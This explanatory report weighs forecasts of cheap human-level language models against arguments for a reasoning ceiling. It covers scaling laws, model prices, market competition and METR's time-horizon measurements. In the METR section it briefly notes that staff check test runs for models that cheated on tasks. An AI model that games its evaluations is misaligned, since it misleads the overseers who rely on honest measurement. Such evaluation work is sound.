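# Will language models become cheap human-level systems, or stop at a reasoning ceiling?

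## What was predicted in 2023, and what do the predictions mean?

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT run on language models that have been further trained to answer questions and do tasks. Since 2023, people have made two competing predictions about these models. The commodity forecast is that human-level language models will be cheap within a few years and available from several interchangeable suppliers. The ceiling argument is that a system built from human data will stop improving near or below the level of the people who produced the data. Each combines several claims, and people who defend one of those claims often have no view on the rest.

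### How a language model works

Text enters a model as tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Almost all large models use a transformer for this computation, a network design from 2017 that passes the text through a fixed number of layers for each token it produces. Within a layer, an operation called attention lets each position in the text use information from earlier positions. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers. A large model has billions of them.

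Pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, sets those numbers. The model predicts each token of a very large body of text from the tokens before it, and after each batch an algorithm slightly adjusts the parameters to make the true next token more probable. The loss measures the model's error. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the text. A probability of one in ten gives a loss of 2.3, and one in two gives 0.69. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues any text it is given.

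Further training turns the base model into an assistant. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which became important after 2023, the model tries problems whose answers can be checked, and training reinforces whatever led to answers that pass.

Much of the confidence of 2023 came from how predictably loss falls with scale. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers with as few as 768 parameters and as many as 1.5 billion. They found that loss follows a power law in each of parameters, data and compute, so long as the other two are not the bottleneck. For parameters the law is L(N) = (N_c/N)^0.076, where N is the number of parameters and N_c a fitted constant, so doubling the parameters multiplies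 the loss by 0.95. For compute the exponent is about 0.05, so the returns are small. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11 per cent, and halving the loss would take roughly a million times the compute. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend in the curve but noted that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats such laws as local empirical models, since different regimes can have different slopes.

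In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) used more than 400 training runs to fit a formula for the loss, L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. D is the number of training tokens, and E is the unpredictability of text itself, which no model can remove. The other two terms are the loss added by having too few parameters and too little training data. Kaplan's group had advised using a tenfold increase in compute to train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann's group found that both should grow equally, by a little over three times each. They tested this by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the same compute as the earlier Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a large range of tasks. It was also cheaper to run because it was a quarter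 of the size, which favours the commodity forecast. But the same result means that every increase in compute requires more text, and the supply of human text is finite.

### GPT-4 in March 2023

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) describes GPT-4 as a transformer trained to predict the next token and then trained further with reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI kept the model's size, training data and compute secret, but disclosed that a curve fitted to models with at most one ten-thousandth of the compute had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss. Its engineers also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve most of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, although the model fell short of the prediction on the easiest group. They acknowledged that some other abilities remained hard to predict. The loss curve alone cannot show how low the loss must be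 before a model can do accountancy.

GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated American bar exam, around the 90th percentile of test-takers, while its predecessor GPT-3.5 scored around the 10th. It reached the 99th percentile on the verbal part of the Graduate Record Examination. But it was below the 5th percentile on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, and solved only 3 of 45 hard problems on Leetcode, an interview practice site. OpenAI described the model as less capable than people in many real-world scenarios, prone to simple reasoning errors and unable to learn from experience. On multiple-choice exams, the base model did as well on average as the finished one, so OpenAI concluded that the exam skills came mainly from pretraining. This partly explains why so many of the arguments in 2023 were about imitation of human text, which then seemed to be the main source of the models'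 abilities.

GPT-4 was a premium product. Microsoft's *Introducing GPT-4 in Azure OpenAI Service* lists launch prices of 3 cents per 1,000 tokens of prompt and 6 cents per 1,000 tokens of answer for the version that could handle about 8,000 tokens at once.

### The case for cheap human-level systems

The forecast has one half about ability and another about price and supply, and different people supplied them.

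On ability, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in 2023 that the timeline depended on the threshold. He thought a model that comes across in an hour's conversation as a generally well-educated person could be two or three years away, according to a commenter who quotes him in a discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030*. In *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023), the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt forecast superhuman coding, hacking and mathematics by 2030.

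Patel laid out the reasoning behind such dates in *Will scaling work?* (December 2023), a dialogue between two invented characters, Believer and Skeptic. Believer argues that performance had improved steadily over eight orders of magnitude of compute, so anyone who expects it to stop improving should explain why. Believer asks why a hard limit on deep learning would appear only at that point, between mediocre and advanced reasoning, when models had already acquired common sense and early reasoning. Spending could also keep growing, since Believer estimates that a model could use 10,000 times GPT-4's compute before it cost one per cent of world output.

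Believer makes two further arguments that reappear throughout the later debate. The first is that prediction forces understanding. A model needs something like a grasp of the theory of evolution to continue a passage from a book on it well, because the theory is the most compact way of getting the next sentence right. The second is that models can keep improving when human text runs short. If a model completes a difficult task once in a hundred attempts, training can reward that success. The success rate then rises to ten in a hundred, then ninety, and the model begins to succeed at harder tasks. For this to work, the model only has to be better at judging its own reasoning than at producing it.

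Patel's own estimate was a 70 per cent chance that scaling, together with better algorithms and hardware, would reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems able to automate most cognitive labour, by 2040. He gave the other 30 per cent to Skeptic. His date is much more cautious than "within a few years", although people sometimes cite the dialogue as an example of short timelines.

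The best-known statement of the half about supply was a leaked Google memo, which Dylan Patel and Afzal Ahmad (2023) published as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. SiliconANGLE's *Google and OpenAI struggling to keep up with open-source AI* (2023) dates the memo to early April 2023 and cites Bloomberg's report that Luke Sernau, a senior engineer, wrote it. He argued that freely available models would outcompete both Google and OpenAI. Search Engine Journal quotes him as writing that Google's models still had a slight edge in quality but the gap was closing fast, and that outsiders were doing with $100 and 13 billion parameters what Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion. The memo was one employee's opinion, and Patel and Ahmad disagreed with it.

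In *On the future of language models* (2023), Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who writes on the long-run effects of AI, estimated that GPT-4 cost about 10 cents per 1,000 tokens, or some 750 words. A person typing 75 words a minute would take ten minutes to produce that much, so the equivalent hourly cost was 60 cents, perhaps 5 per cent of the minimum wage in a rich country. (Microsoft's launch price for answers alone gives 36 cents.) He pictured a large workforce of fairly expert people who work very fast for almost nothing and are all slightly drunk. His calculation covers only the typing and leaves out the cost of checking the work, which could easily be higher with workers this unreliable.

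### The case for a ceiling

Patel's Skeptic first claims that a model able to write a scientific paper would need about 100,000 times more good text than exists. Skeptic doubts that training a model on its own output would fill the gap, because new reasoning has no test of success as clear as winning a game of Go. Skeptic adds that, as of late 2023, reinforcement learning had only brought out abilities that a model already had, and that nobody had shown it could create new ones.

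Skeptic then questions whether the models generalise. They had trained on text that would take a person 20,000 years to read, yet they still struggled with simple inversions, such as naming Tom Cruise's mother but failing to name her son. If that much text produced only mediocre reasoning, Skeptic argues, perhaps no amount would produce good reasoning. Skeptic also distrusts the benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks on which developers compare models. GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, but Skeptic sees MMLU as a test of memory. On SWE-bench, where a model must resolve real problems in software projects, GPT-4 scored 1.7 per cent and Anthropic's Claude 2 scored 4.8 per cent.

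Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta and a winner of the Turing Award, attributed language models' limits to their design. According to an attendee's *Summary of Yann LeCun's talk at Northeastern* (2023), he said that the models could draft text and generate code but could not plan, and predicted that they would have a very short shelf life. In an October post, LeCun (2023) wrote that more size and more data would not fix their limited reasoning and planning. LeCun (2024) presented the mathematical core of his case in slides for a lecture at Harvard. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off the tree of correct continuations, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. With an error rate of 1 per cent, a 100-token answer has a 37 per cent chance of staying correct, and a 500-token answer has a chance of less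 than 1 per cent. The argument depends on the assumptions that errors occur independently and that no later token can repair an earlier one. LeCun also objected in the slides that the model performs a constant number of computational steps between input and output, however hard the question is.

LeCun has kept his conclusion but now puts more emphasis on the physical world. The Next Web's *Meta's AI chief* (2024) reports him calling language models a "dead end" on the path to human-level intelligence. He argued that most human knowledge is not language, and that a four-year-old has taken in 50 times more data than the largest models, mainly by looking at things. Kahn's *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (2026) reports that at Davos in January 2026, LeCun granted that the systems pass the bar exam and write code, but attributed this to language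 being easy. He said they lack a world model, an internal means of predicting the effects of an action. By then he had left Meta to found a company that tries to build one from video.

At the start of December 2023, Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, said that nearly everyone, including LeCun and OpenAI's Sam Altman, agreed that current language models were not a path to superintelligence. He likened the models to very flexible, compressed search engines and said they failed at simple puzzles that require backtracking unless the puzzle resembled something in their training. He also thought they were becoming slower and more expensive. These views make him a sceptic about both halves of the commodity forecast.

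### Human-level, commodity, ceiling

These positions use the same words for different things. The table separates the claims, with an observation that would count against each.

| Word | Version | Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level | Tests | The model scores as well as people on exams and benchmarks | Scores that collapse on fresh questions |
| | Tasks | It completes pieces of work that take a skilled person hours or days | Low success rates on realistic work |
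| | Jobs | It holds a post for months, with no more supervision than a person needs | Employers who still need people to direct and repair its work |
| Commodity | Falling price | A fixed level of ability costs less each year | Flat or rising cost per finished task |
| | Interchangeable suppliers | Buyers can switch between several sellers at little loss | One firm holding a lasting lead |
| | Open weights | Anyone can download and run a model of that level | Open models falling steadily further behind |
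| Ceiling | Data | Human text runs out, or copying it yields no more than its authors' ability | Gains from data that no person wrote |
| | Architecture | The transformer cannot carry out some kinds of reasoning | A transformer-based model doing that reasoning reliably |
| | Weak generalisation | Models fail on problems unlike their training examples | Success on problems that are new in kind |

The bar exam shows that even in its narrowest sense, "human-level" depends on which humans a model is compared with. Eric Martínez re-examined the claim that GPT-4 scored in the 90th percentile. According to *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), he placed it at the 68th percentile of people who sat the exam in July, the 45th of those who qualified as attorneys, and the 15th of qualified attorneys on the written parts. *Caveat Lector* (2024), a study of language models in legal practice, acknowledges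 that the performance was impressive but finds that a pass offers little insight into how a model would handle a client's actual problem. Patel's Skeptic argues more generally that common benchmarks do not measure whether a system can do a job over the course of a month.

Forecasters often use different rows of the table without saying so. Amodei's 2023 prediction about an hour of conversation describes a kind of test. Kahn reports that Amodei spoke at Davos of models replacing the work of all software developers within a year, which is a claim about jobs. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind set a standard higher than all three rows, requiring every cognitive capability that people have, including those of the greatest scientists and artists. He judged current systems nowhere near it.

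Language models could also become a "commodity" in one sense but not another. A single dominant firm could cut its prices every year. Open models could stay a constant distance behind the frontier (the most capable models of the day) and still give everyone access to models as good as last year's best. Sernau's memo was about open models, whereas Cotton-Barratt's 60 cents came from one company's price list.

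The cause of a ceiling matters because each cause suggests a different remedy. A ceiling set by data rises when someone finds another source of training signal. One set by the architecture stays until the design changes, and LeCun demands such a change. If the cause is weak generalisation, a model would improve at the tasks developers give it training examples for and at little else. The height of the ceiling matters as much as its cause. Howard was talking about superintelligence, while LeCun was talking about the ordinary intelligence of people and animals in a physical world. A model could fall short of both and still do a great deal of office work.

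### Cheap and capped at once

The two expectations can both be true unless the ceiling lies below the forecast level of ability, and Cotton-Barratt comes close to saying in his essay that both are. He argues that a language model in its basic form emulates what people write, so its progress should slow somewhere near the best human performance, and it is a mistake to extrapolate the trend from GPT-2 through GPT-4 far beyond human level. Yet copies that work at about expert level for a small fraction of the minimum wage could change the world on something like the scale of the industrial revolution, mainly through expert advice, software and management. He expected much of this within five to ten years. He thought research and the ability to form and carry out plans would be harder, and guessed that nearly full automation would take five to fifteen years.

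He thinks a model could get past this ceiling and exceed human performance if it were trained on tasks with a clear measure of success, or if surrounding software gave it time to reflect on a problem through many steps. His view doesn't fit either camp well, because he expects cheap expertise early, a slowdown near the human level for systems that only imitate, and possibly slower progress beyond that level by other means.

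In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025), Nicholas Carlini argues for staying uncertain about how capable language models will become. Carlini, a security researcher who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote the essay, admits that he thought language models were toys until about 2021. He would not be surprised if they outperformed experts at most economically useful cognitive work within three to five years. He would also not be surprised if, after five years, they had only improved in normal ways and become considerably cheaper, which would again make them a commodity with a ceiling.

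He disagrees with people who rule out either outcome. We know from physics why no tower or balloon will reach the moon, but nobody has a comparable law for language models, only a series of limits they supposedly cannot pass. He lists several (learning from a handful of examples, exceeding the quality of the training data, reasoning beyond a fixed depth) and thinks models had already partly passed each of them by March 2025. He considers producing new knowledge the limit most likely to hold, though he finds it hard even to state precisely. He also observes that most technologies hit unforeseen trouble when people scale them by many orders of magnitude. He believes something fundamental will get in the way of language models too, but has no idea what.

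Carlini also dislikes the phrase "human-level" and would rather ask whether a model can do specific useful tasks. He offers to work with anyone convinced of a limit to publish a set of problems that people find trivial but that they expect no model to solve soon, and then wait a year or two. He gives the models a 70 per cent chance of solving them.

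## How cheap has a given level of ability become?

Developers pay for a language model by the token, at one rate for input (the text they send) and a higher rate for output (the text the model writes). These published rates aren't enough to compare models, because models differ in how well they answer and in how many tokens they need. A buyer with a specific task needs to know the price of completing it at a fixed quality, while a buyer who always wants the most capable model needs to know the price of the current best one. The price of reaching a given test score has fallen steeply since 2023, but a request to the best model can cost more than it did then.

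### One request in 2023 and 2026

Microsoft's launch prices for GPT-4 were $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's low-cost model, came out in September 2026 at $0.10 and $0.50. Franzen (2026) reports in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* that OpenAI calls these prices permanent. *RealityBench* (2026), a test of how well models document physical work, lists the same prices, taken from OpenAI's price page on 23 September.

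Suppose a customer sends 2,000 tokens, about 1,500 words, and gets 500 tokens back. With GPT-4, the input cost 6 cents and the output 3 cents. With Luna, they cost 0.02 cents and 0.025 cents, so the total falls from 9 cents to 0.045 cents, a factor of 200. But newer models often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering, and suppliers charge for it at the output rate. If Luna writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning, the request costs 0.295 cents and the factor drops to about 30.

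The comparison is only fair if GPT-6 Luna is at least as able as GPT-4. One check is GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology on which guessing would score 25 per cent. GPT-4 scored 33 per cent, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Luna, the predecessor of GPT-6 Luna, scored 75 per cent at about 0.04 cents a question. Franzen adds that GPT-6 Luna improves on its predecessor's benchmark results. At GPT-5.6 Luna's September price of $1.20 per million output tokens, 0.04 cents buys at most about 330 tokens, so that model did not need long reasoning to beat GPT-4 by a wide margin. For questions like these, the saving is probably closer to 200-fold than 30-fold.

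### What the price studies measure

In 2025 Epoch AI measured how quickly the price per token of matching a fixed benchmark score had fallen. For each reference model, it found later models that scored at least as well, kept those that set a new low price, and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the prices. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens, assuming three input tokens for every output token. The price of matching its GPQA score fell to $15 with GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, 50 cents with Claude 3 Haiku in March 2024, and 13 cents with Gemini 1.5 Flash in May 2024. The fitted line for that score drops 40-fold a year. Across six benchmarks and various reference models, the rate of decline ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year.

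The upper end of that range is weak evidence because it is an annual rate extrapolated from four models over seven months, when the price of matching GPT-4o's GPQA score fell from $7.50 to 12 cents. The 40-fold decline was also less steady than the smooth line suggests, since the price of matching GPT-4's score fell only from 13 cents to 12 between May and December 2024. Epoch's analysts were unsure that the fastest drops would persist.

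The price per token also doesn't reflect the growth in the number of tokens models use. A model that reasons at length can have a lower price per token and still cost more to run. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) therefore multiplies the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest available price to get the cost of running the whole test. It then regresses the logarithm of that cost on the model's score and the date. The coefficient on the date shows how fast the cost of reaching a given score changes.

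Gundlach and colleagues' data run from April 2024 to November 2025. Among models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost, the cost of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold a year on a set of competition mathematics problems. They summarise this as 5 to 10 times a year. On SWE-bench Verified, a vetted set of software problems, they estimate a 4.7-fold yearly fall from only 13 data points. The 90 per cent interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so the cost of a given coding score may not have fallen at all.

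The rate also depended on the score. The cost fell 31-fold a year in the top band of GPQA scores, but only 1.7-fold in the lowest.

Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI with Luke Emberson, also measures the cost of reaching a given score, using five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill since 2023. For each score, Roodman and Emberson looked for the cheapest combination of model and amount of reasoning at each date. The cost fell by an average of 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports quarterly falls of 39 to 43 per cent for games and 50 to 52 per cent for mathematics. These rates compound to between 7-fold and 19-fold a year, which overlaps with the range from Gundlach's group.

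Roodman and Emberson also found that the cost of matching a record score falls fastest when the record is new. It falls by about 66 per cent a quarter at first, or 75-fold a year, and by 32 per cent a quarter after two years, or less than 5-fold a year. The example that most coverage repeats comes from the fast phase. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond at about 30 cents a question, and within 18 months GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score at 1/725 of the cost. That is a fall of about 80-fold a year, six times the average. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* points out that Epoch's chart extrapolates the years before 2023, so the claim of a 13-fold annual fall over five years is based on about three years of measurement.

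*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates a much slower fall in price across the market as a whole. Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and estimated each model's ability from its scores on up to 64 benchmarks. Zhu then fitted the regression log(price) = α + β × ability + δ, with a separate δ for each month, so that changes in δ track the price per token at constant ability. From January 2025 to July 2026, that price fell about 40 per cent a year (95 per cent interval 10 to 59). A 40 per cent fall is a factor of 1.7, compared with Roodman's 13.

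In Zhu's data, the prices of existing models fell only about 7 per cent a year, and the average price of the models on sale rose slightly. The decline in the index came entirely from new models that offered more ability at a similar price. Half of that decline came in two months of 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the market, and the index did not fall from January to July 2026. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds a similar pace of decline within price tiers, with prices halving in 1.1 years for economy models and 1.55 years for mid-tier models.

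Much of the gap between Zhu's and Roodman's estimates comes from their different assumptions about buyers. Roodman assumes a buyer who switches to the cheapest adequate option as soon as it appears, and he counts the savings when a model needs fewer tokens. Zhu weights every listing equally, including bad bargains, and counts only the price per token. Zhu also found that the price of the cheapest model above the median ability of January 2025 fell by only 37 per cent a year. This is consistent with the other studies, which also find slow price declines for old or modest abilities.

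All these measurements depend on benchmarks, and developers can tune a cheap model to a well-known test. Zhu examined the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones. Nine could be checked statistically, and six of those behaved differently for models released in different years, which is consistent with test questions leaking into training data. Removing the six left the ranking of models almost unchanged but lowered the estimated decline from 40 to 29 per cent a year, and the uncertainty interval then included zero.

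Zhu originally also reported a quality-adjusted price per completed task, but withdrew the result in the November 2026 revision. In the new series, the price rises by 36 per cent a year, rises by 120 per cent or falls by 38 per cent, depending on the window, and every interval includes zero. Zhu had only one measurement of how many tokens each model uses, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to all the earlier months. The series also cover just 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's cost frontier, so they can't be used to test Epoch's result.

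A fair estimate is that the price of achieving a score that was recently out of reach falls by a factor of 5 to 13 a year for buyers who keep switching models, while those who stay with one model save very little.

### The price of the best model

In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both charged $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for their flagship models, down from $10 and $50 in September. The November prices are about a quarter of GPT-4's launch price for input and two-thirds for output. The table uses makers' prices compiled by TecAdmin (2026) to calculate the cost of the request from the worked example.

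| Model | Input, $ per million | Output, $ per million | Request without reasoning | Request with 5,000 reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 30 | 60 | 9.0 cents | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8 | 40 | 3.6 cents | 23.6 cents |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 8 | 40 | 3.6 cents | 23.6 cents |
| Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon, from 1 December | 4 | 20 | 1.8 cents | 11.8 cents |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 3 | 15 | 1.35 cents | 8.85 cents |
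| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 1.50 | 7.50 | 0.68 cents | 4.4 cents |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.045 cents | 0.295 cents |

Users cannot switch off reasoning in Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, so for these two the last column is closer to real use. The request costs more with either model than it did with GPT-4 once the reasoning exceeds about 1,350 tokens. An introductory offer halves the listed rates for Google's Carbon and Argon until the end of November.

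The number of tokens matters even more for agents, models that use software tools to work through a task in many steps. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) compares agents that work with data. At list prices in October, a basic run cost $8.46 per task with GPT-6 Astra, about 150 times the 5.5 cents it cost with a GLM model from the Chinese company Z.AI. But *DISCERN* (2026), which tests agents on scientific work, puts GLM-5.3 at 58 cents a task and a model that costs $10 and $50 per million tokens at 69 cents. The second model's tokens cost roughly 8 to 12 times as much, so it must have used far fewer of them to cost nearly the same per task.

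Gundlach's group tracked the cost of running the record-holding model on each benchmark. That cost rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, even as the cost of any fixed score fell. Both can happen because the last few points are expensive to gain. If inference (running the model) becomes 10 times cheaper but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much of it, the record costs 10 times more. On GPQA Diamond, models improved only about half as fast once the regression held the cost of the test constant. Spending mattered less for mathematics and software, where the records rose only 12 to 14 per cent faster than cost-adjusted scores.

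Costs are rising partly because models are doing harder work. Epoch AI argues that difficult tasks often take more steps, and that a better-trained model does not seem to fit many more steps into each token. An essay from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that frontier models do tasks of the length they complete half the time for roughly 3 per cent of what a person would cost. This share has not increased as the tasks have grown longer. Someone still has to check which attempts succeeded, and that can take a skilled person's time.

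### Why prices fell

Gundlach and colleagues used open-weight models to separate the causes of falling prices. Any company can host these models, so sellers have little room for a markup and price declines should mostly reflect technology. Among open models, the cost of a given GPQA score fell 4.6-fold a year. Cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of about 1.4, which leaves 3.2 for better algorithms, a broad category that includes better training data. Across open and closed models, the cost fell 5.3-fold a year, and they attribute the remaining factor of about 1.2 to competition, which reduces margins. For mathematics, the same calculation gives a competition factor of 2.5. This split is only a rough guide because the intervals are wide (2.2 to 9.6 for the open-model figure of 4.6).

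Many of the better algorithms save money by reducing the computation for each token. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which gives it much of the large model's ability at a lower running cost. Developers also train small models on far more text than Hoffmann's group recommended, because a company that expects billions of requests can save money overall by spending more on training to get a smaller model. The venture capital firm a16z calls this a major reason for the decline and also credits better tuning after pretraining. A third method, the mixture of experts, passes each token through only part of the network. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters but uses 71 billion of them, about 3 per cent, at a time.

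Suppliers have made serving cheaper too. OpenAI told VentureBeat that improvements in inference and caching let it cut the prices of Luna and its mid-priced model Sol. Caching stores the computation for text that a customer sends repeatedly, such as a long set of instructions. Cached input for GPT-6.2 Astra costs 40 cents per million tokens, a twentieth of the normal rate. This discount helps agents most because they resend the same material at every step.

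Some of the fall in prices may come from shrinking markups rather than lower costs. Roodman and Emberson suggest, according to Hindustan Times, that suppliers charge a scarcity premium for a new ability until rivals catch up. Prices can also be below cost if suppliers are trying to win customers, and they can rise when an offer ends, as with Carbon and Argon.

### Is this a commodity market?

The market for abilities that were new a year or so ago is largely a commodity market. Luna costs the same as Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 for prompts under 100,000 tokens. Franzen's price comparison shows Xiaomi, DeepSeek and Meta all selling models close to Luna's price, and GPT-6 Sol at exactly the price of Claude Sonnet 5. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze prices within six weeks in 2026. A buyer of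 routine summaries has plenty of alternatives, though identical prices alone don't prove that this is a commodity market, since a few large sellers can also match one another's prices.

Luke Sernau was right in his "no moat" memo, which became public in May 2023, that technical leads would be short. Edwards and Emberson estimated in May 2026 that open models were four months behind the best closed ones (Epoch AI, *Our latest work*). A 2024 Epoch study had estimated a lag of about a year. Even open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's review of its 2025 work.

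The lead also moves between the closed suppliers. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each released a new top model between 9 and 17 November 2026, and TecAdmin says the leaders change every few weeks. Often no model leads on everything. In Anthropic's own results, Fable 5.2 scores 51.4 per cent on AutomationBench, behind Gemini 4 Carbon at 53.9 per cent. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) also reports that the leading model differs by task, and finds that budget models match the flagship of one quarter earlier on most agentic and professional benchmarks.

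Open models have so far not outcompeted OpenAI and Google, contrary to Sernau's prediction. When Gundlach's group mapped cost against GPQA score in November 2025, open models offered the best value at low and middling cost, but closed models mostly held the highest scores. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that the threat from open models is smaller than it looks because the companies at the frontier keep making older levels of ability cheaper. An open model that catches up with last year's best therefore also has to beat this year's price for it. Moonshot AI lists its open-weight model Kimi K3 at $3 and $15 on its own service, 50% more than GPT-6 Sol. The cheap training that Sernau described has not reached the frontier either, where training costs have risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to an Epoch estimate cited by Hindustan Times.

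Switching suppliers can mean rewriting code. Fable 5.2, for example, returns an error when software forces it to use a particular tool. Anthropic sells Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards, mainly to organisations that pass its checks. Customers can't always keep using the same model either, since OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5 and o3 on 11 December 2026.

Revenue is the clearest evidence against a pure commodity market. Qwen4-Max, which TecAdmin calls the cheapest frontier-class model of November, costs $1.50 for input and $4.50 for output. Customers still pay OpenAI and Anthropic more than five times as much for input and nearly nine times as much for output. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts annual revenue per employee in May 2026 at about $14 million for Anthropic and $6.5 million for OpenAI. No other technology company in the Forbes Global 2000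 earned as much per employee, and both companies were still growing rapidly, with annualised revenue in the tens of billions of dollars.

These companies spend so much on computing that high revenue per employee does not mean high profit. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. Tom's Hardware doubts that large profits are possible when any advantage is so brief. Customers are clearly willing to pay a premium for the newest ability, but suppliers have to keep spending to offer it.

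## Can language models do a person's work?

Falling prices matter to an employer only if the model can do the work. Doing a job takes more than answering test questions with a fixed form and a short answer, because a job consists of longer pieces of work that someone has to define, carry out and check. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task a model can complete, and its chart of the results is one of the best known in AI.

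### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as how long people typically take to do tasks that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. The horizon describes how difficult the tasks are. The model usually finishes them several times faster than a person.

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them as they complete tasks as fast as they can. It defines a task's length as the geometric mean of their successful times. When it lacks reliable times for a task, it uses estimates or times from its own quality checks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The model being tested then attempts each task six times in a harness that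 gives it tools. A program scores the results, and staff look for runs in which the model cheated.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person takes to do a task, h is the 50 per cent horizon, the task length at which the probability of success is one half, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80 per cent horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve crosses 0.8.

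A model that succeeds half the time on tasks of a given length may still be reliable on some of them. GPT-5's measured horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knows which tasks the model can do will therefore see it fail far less than half the time.

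### From four minutes to a working week

Most of the measurements below come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The Claude Opus 4.5 measurement comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

| Model | Released | 50 per cent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
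| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes (original suite) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

GPT-5 has two values because METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026 and corrected an error in March. The horizon grew 180-fold in the 35 months from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, doubling about every 4.7 months.

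The estimated growth rate depends on which models and dates are included. The original paper found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. METR (2026), using the larger set of tasks but before the March correction, estimated 89 days since 2024. Extending the trend by a year multiplies the horizon by 3.3 at the first rate and by 17 at the second.

The longest estimates on the chart are also the least certain. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that are too hard for the model. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks available, and Lee notes that the confidence interval for its 12-hour estimate runs from 5 to 66 hours. When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

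METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR added open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models can complete tasks that would take a person a working week, and that the length of task they can complete doubles every 3.6 months. The Newsroom America and Faisal accounts are second-hand, and the human times for the longest tasks are estimates.

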